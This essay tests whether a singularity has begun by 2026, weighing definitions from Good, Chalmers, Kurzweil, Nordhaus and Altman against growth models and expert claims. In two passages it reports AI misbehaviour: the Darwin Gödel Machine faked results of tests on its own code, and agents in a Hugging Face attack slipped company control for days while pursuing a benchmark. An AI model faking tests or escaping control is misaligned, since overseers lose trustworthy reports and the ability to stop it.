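Chalmers cites a classification that links the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with "accelerating change". On this view, technological change should keep speeding up. But Vinge had already called accelerating progress the central feature of the twentieth century. Unless someone specifies how fast change must be to count as a singularity, acceleration can't show that one began in 2026 rather than 1950.

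Kurzweil's dates are easier to check. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A singularity in 2026 would be about 19 years early by that timetable.

### Chalmers: a chain of generations

Chalmers turns Good's idea into an argument whose steps we can examine separately. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that we will get AI within centuries unless something prevents it, and that AI+ and then AI++ will each follow within decades.

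The last step requires each system to create another that is significantly more intelligent than itself. This works only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, but none gets more than about 21% above the starting point.

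We would therefore need to see the gains persist over several generations of models. Suppose a company builds three models in a row, each designed almost entirely by the one before. Each improves on its predecessor by the same amount on a fixed set of tests, and the work takes six months, then five, then four, with no extra chips or staff. That would be good evidence for the core sense. A single model that helps people build the next one faster would be much weaker evidence, because the help might not grow.

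Chalmers also shows that the argument needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability. It doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities will then improve to the extent that they depend on the first one. An explosion in programming ability might also improve mathematical ability but leave the ability to calm an angry customer almost unchanged.

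In principle, a system less intelligent than people could start the chain if it was good enough at improving systems like itself.

### Growth that never ends and growth that runs out of time

People often treat exponential growth as a sign of a singularity, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows each year at 0.1 times its current level:

level after t years = e^(0.1t)

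The level doubles every 6.9 years forever. It eventually exceeds any value you choose, but it is finite on every date.

Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of the level. This could happen if a better AI were also better at improving AI:

growth per year = 0.1 × level²

level after t years = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)

The level doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25. If the pattern continues, the total time stays below 10 years, however many doublings we include. The curve is a hyperbola, like the most extreme curve in Epoch AI's test, and at year 10 its formula divides by zero.

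| Year | Growth proportional to the level | Growth proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The curves are almost identical at first, so they can't be distinguished with one or two years of imprecise data. A doubling time that keeps shrinking is the sign to look for, because a single drop, such as from seven months to four, could be a switch to a shorter but constant doubling time.

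The strength of the feedback greatly affects when the curve reaches infinity. If growth is proportional to the level raised to the power of 1.1 instead of 2, the first three doublings take 6.7, 6.2 and 5.8 years, and the curve reaches infinity only at year 100. Doubling times can also keep shrinking without the curve ever reaching infinity at a finite date. For example, if doubling times follow the series 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 years (6 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) and the series continues, their total grows without limit.

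Chalmers describes an AI version of the finite date, in which a machine takes two years to design one that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The new machine does the same amount of design work in one year, and the next in six months. Ten generations take just under four years, by which time the machines are 1,024 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent. Mathematically, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process before it reached infinity, but argues that the machines could far exceed human ability before then.

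We can try this test on the dates when Anthropic released its models, which Shivam takes from an analysis in Forbes. The gaps between major releases were 444 days, then 186, then 73, each about 0.4 times the one before. Continuing the pattern would have given next gaps of 29 and 12 days, and infinitely many releases within about seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days across 2026. Release dates are also a bad measure of capability, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

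If AI were heading for a finite-date singularity, its yearly gain in ECI points would keep rising without limit. The gain rose in 2024 but has since stayed at around 15 points a year. The unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined did improve faster, but one doubling of the pace is equally consistent with a one-time increase and the start of a runaway process.

### A singularity in the national accounts

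In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) uses ordinary economic statistics to define a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. At that rate the economy would double in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

Fast computers alone wouldn't produce such growth. As Nordhaus puts it, consumers may love their iPhones, but they can't eat the electronic output. Growth also depends on how well computers can replace labour and other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily producers switch between two inputs when their relative cost changes. An elasticity of 0 means they must always use the two in the same proportions. The earlier calculations for researchers had an elasticity of 0 when the mix of coding and other work was fixed, and 1 when the two were multiplied.

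A common formula for elasticities other than 1 is

output = (½ × machines^p + ½ × labour^p)^(1/p), where p = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity

The table starts with machines, labour and output all at 1. It shows how output changes if machines increase and labour stays the same.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the machines | Output with 10,000 times the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
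| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the shortage of labour stops output from ever passing 2. With an elasticity of 2, output eventually rises almost in proportion to the machines. Growth then speeds up without limit, because the economy can use its output to build more machines and the machines keep improving.

In one simulation, Nordhaus assumed a constant labour force, machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year around when capital owners received 80% of all income. Wages also grew faster and faster, because even a tiny share of such an economy would be worth a great deal.

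He then looked for early signs of this process in US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| A rising share of income for capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
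| Capital growing ever faster than output | The ratio had slowly fallen since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology taking a larger share of capital | Growth, mostly in software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Fast growth that the statistics miss | No broad sign of it in other industries | Negative |

The two positive results don't point to a singularity soon. If capital's share of income kept rising at the recent rate, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information technology would take more than a century to reach that level. Nordhaus also warns that economists don't understand well why capital's share has risen, so the rise may have little to do with computers.

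These data end in 2014 or 2015, before language models, and Nordhaus extrapolated slow trends that AI could break. So his negative results are weak evidence about 2026. The 20% threshold is still useful, and no large economy is growing nearly that fast.

Even so, ordinary growth figures can't rule out an intelligence explosion inside an AI company. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that businesses would still have to reorganise their work, and employees would have to learn when to trust the new systems. AI companies can also grow very fast without adding much to overall economic growth. If an industry that makes up 0.5% of the economy triples in a year, it adds one percentage point to growth.

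### What the executives said in 2026

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI had effectively arrived |
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" |
| 22 July | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| 22 November | Elon Musk | "Welcome to the Singularity" |

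These are different claims. Huang's was about AGI, which could exist without an intelligence explosion, so it is compatible with his later dismissal of singularity talk as "made up", reported by The Week. Hassabis described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, which implies that the singularity is still to come. Only Musk and Altman said it had arrived, and Axios reports that Musk had been saying so since January.

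Altman was more careful in writing. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) quotes his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", in which he wrote that "the takeoff has started". But he was describing researchers who use AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from an AI rewriting its own code without help.

That narrower claim is testable, and it is supported by METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that AI had caused most of a rough doubling in the company's pace. The essay also raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month, which would be 10 or 120 times faster, compared with METR's estimate of about 2 times for Anthropic.

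An AI system can improve its own code without causing an intelligence explosion. Kahn describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly proposed and tested changes to its own program. Over 80 generations, its score on a programming benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. But the agent was rewriting the software around a language model, not training a better model. It also sometimes faked the results of tests on its code.

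### The objections

When a reporter asked whether we had reached the singularity, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral (2026), meaning that Altman doesn't believe it either. Altman had recently said that AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That would be an odd forecast if he thought AI was already improving itself. This is a good objection if Altman meant the core sense of "singularity", but a weaker one if he meant the gradual process he described in 2025.

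Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". He is right under every definition here except the loose one.

Gary Marcus disputes the claim. He says that the singularity means a step beyond AGI, that we can still switch AI systems off, and that companies which boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes ten tasks that Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage chose as a test for AGI, such as writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries.

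Marcus's tasks are a reasonable test for Good's machine, which must excel at everything. They are less relevant to Chalmers's version, because an AI might build better AI without being able to write a good film. The rehired staff show that AI can't yet do certain jobs, but an explosion in AI research could begin before AI can do them.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, make two main objections. The first is that today's models can't make themselves smarter, because their weights stay fixed in use and every improvement comes from a process that people start. The point about people is much stronger than the point about weights, since a model with fixed weights can still help build its successor. Axios likewise reports that humans still choose research goals, check results and run the computing infrastructure.

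Their other objection is that human and machine intelligence are too different to rank on a single scale. This is a problem for anyone who says that AI has "surpassed" people in general. But Chalmers had already answered it for the core sense of the singularity, which requires only one self-improving ability.

Riemer and Peter also say that AI models have no goals of their own. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expects a singularity to include AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. Good's and Chalmers's definitions don't require either, because a machine that designed ever better machines on its owners' instructions would still produce an intelligence explosion.

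Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that programmers have long done so with compilers. Such a feedback loop can run for a long time without causing runaway growth, but a stronger one might still cause it, so the size of AI's contribution matters more than the fact that it contributes.

### The case that it has begun

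TechCentral asked two South African experts, who agreed that recursive self-improvement was the right test for the singularity. Steven Boykey Sidley said that AI passes it, because Claude will design and write the next version of Claude with people involved "only at the edges". TechCentral replied that writing most of a company's code isn't the same as designing a new model, which also involves choosing the training data and the evaluations. It added that Sidley's claim is a forecast. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand was not confident that we had reached the singularity. He warned that most of the evidence will at first be inside the AI companies, so outsiders may learn about it late.

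Sidley and the author James Barrat also cite the attack on Hugging Face. Barrat told a reporter that AI had "slipped from our control". The attack showed that a company could lose control of its agents for days. But the agents were pursuing a benchmark score that people had set for them, and they didn't build a successor. The attack provides evidence about security and control, but hardly any about an intelligence explosion.

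The claims grew bolder in November. On 20 November, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859. Two days later, Musk declared that "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, replied that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

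Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026) points out that even a confirmed proof would not show that AI is superintelligent in general or that it can improve itself without limit.

*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 28 November 2026) offers a fuller argument that doesn't depend on any single result. Bauschard says AI now produces new knowledge and people use some of it to build better AI. He acknowledges that nobody has independently checked several of the results.

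His most relevant example is OpenAI's October proof about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of the work of running a model. The proof shows that the work can grow more slowly with table size than earlier proofs had shown. For very large tables, doubling the size would multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with about 5.2 under the previous record. Other mathematicians have since written up the argument and extended it.

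But earlier record-setting methods of this kind save computation only on tables far larger than those in real models, so the result may not make training cheaper. To count as part of a self-improving loop, the result would have to help produce a better model, which would then have to make further improvements of the same kind.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin described something closer to such a loop. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes him as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. It also reports that OpenAI gave its newest model a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Brin's remark fits Altman's "larval" version because people are still part of the process. OpenAI's rating concerns what the model can do, and doesn't show that improvements are already compounding.

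Some of the most worried forecasters think the decisive step is still to come. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project moved its forecast five months earlier after METR's report and now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. Its co-founder Eli Lifland worries that people might lose control of their future within three to twelve months. If he is right, the verdicts below could soon be out of date, but his forecast is not evidence that an explosion has already started.

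### Does AI have to learn faster than people?

Most of these definitions don't require AI to learn faster than people. An AI that needs a million attempts to master chip design could still improve chips if it can make those attempts quickly and cheaply in a simulation. Its copies could then use the skill everywhere. Slow learning might hold back research that depends on long or expensive experiments. Bostrom also thinks the lack of continual learning is one reason current systems show only the beginnings of self-improvement. But these points concern what AI may need in practice and aren't part of the definitions.

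Good's definition is the main exception. If learning counts as an intellectual activity, his machine must learn better than any person, so LeCun's example of the teenage driver is a fair objection to a claim that a system is superintelligent in Good's sense.

Fast learning isn't enough for a singularity either. For thousands of years, children have learned language from far fewer words than language models need, and this hasn't caused an intelligence explosion. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than most people to learn ARC Prize's games, but winning them didn't produce a better model. Faster learning would contribute to a singularity only if it made the AI better at building other AI systems.

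### The definitions and the evidence

| Definition | Required observation | Evidence in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | A machine far better than people at all intellectual work designs a better machine | Superhuman results on some tasks, with people still directing AI research | Unmet |
| Vinge's limit of prediction | Superhuman intelligence drives progress, and forecasts fail even at short range | GPT-6 Astra's score was close to the trend line | Unmet |
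| A threshold that nobody can notice crossing (Bostrom's comparison) | None at the time | None possible | Untestable |
| Kurzweil's accelerating change | Technology keeps changing faster | Some AI measures have sped up, but the definition sets no minimum pace | Untestable without a threshold |
| Kurzweil's dates | Human-level AI by about 2029, and a merger with people by about 2045 | Neither date has arrived | Unmet so far |
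| Chalmers's core sense | Several generations of AI, each designed by the last and significantly better | AI helps people design the next model | Unmet |
| Chalmers's strict sense | Doubling times shrink towards zero | The ECI has risen at a steady rate since late 2024 | Unmet, and physics rules out actual infinity |
| Nordhaus's economic version | The economy grows by more than 20% a year | No large economy is close | Unmet |
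| Altman's "larval" self-improvement (2025) | AI helps researchers build better AI faster | METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, though much of the evidence is private | Probably met |
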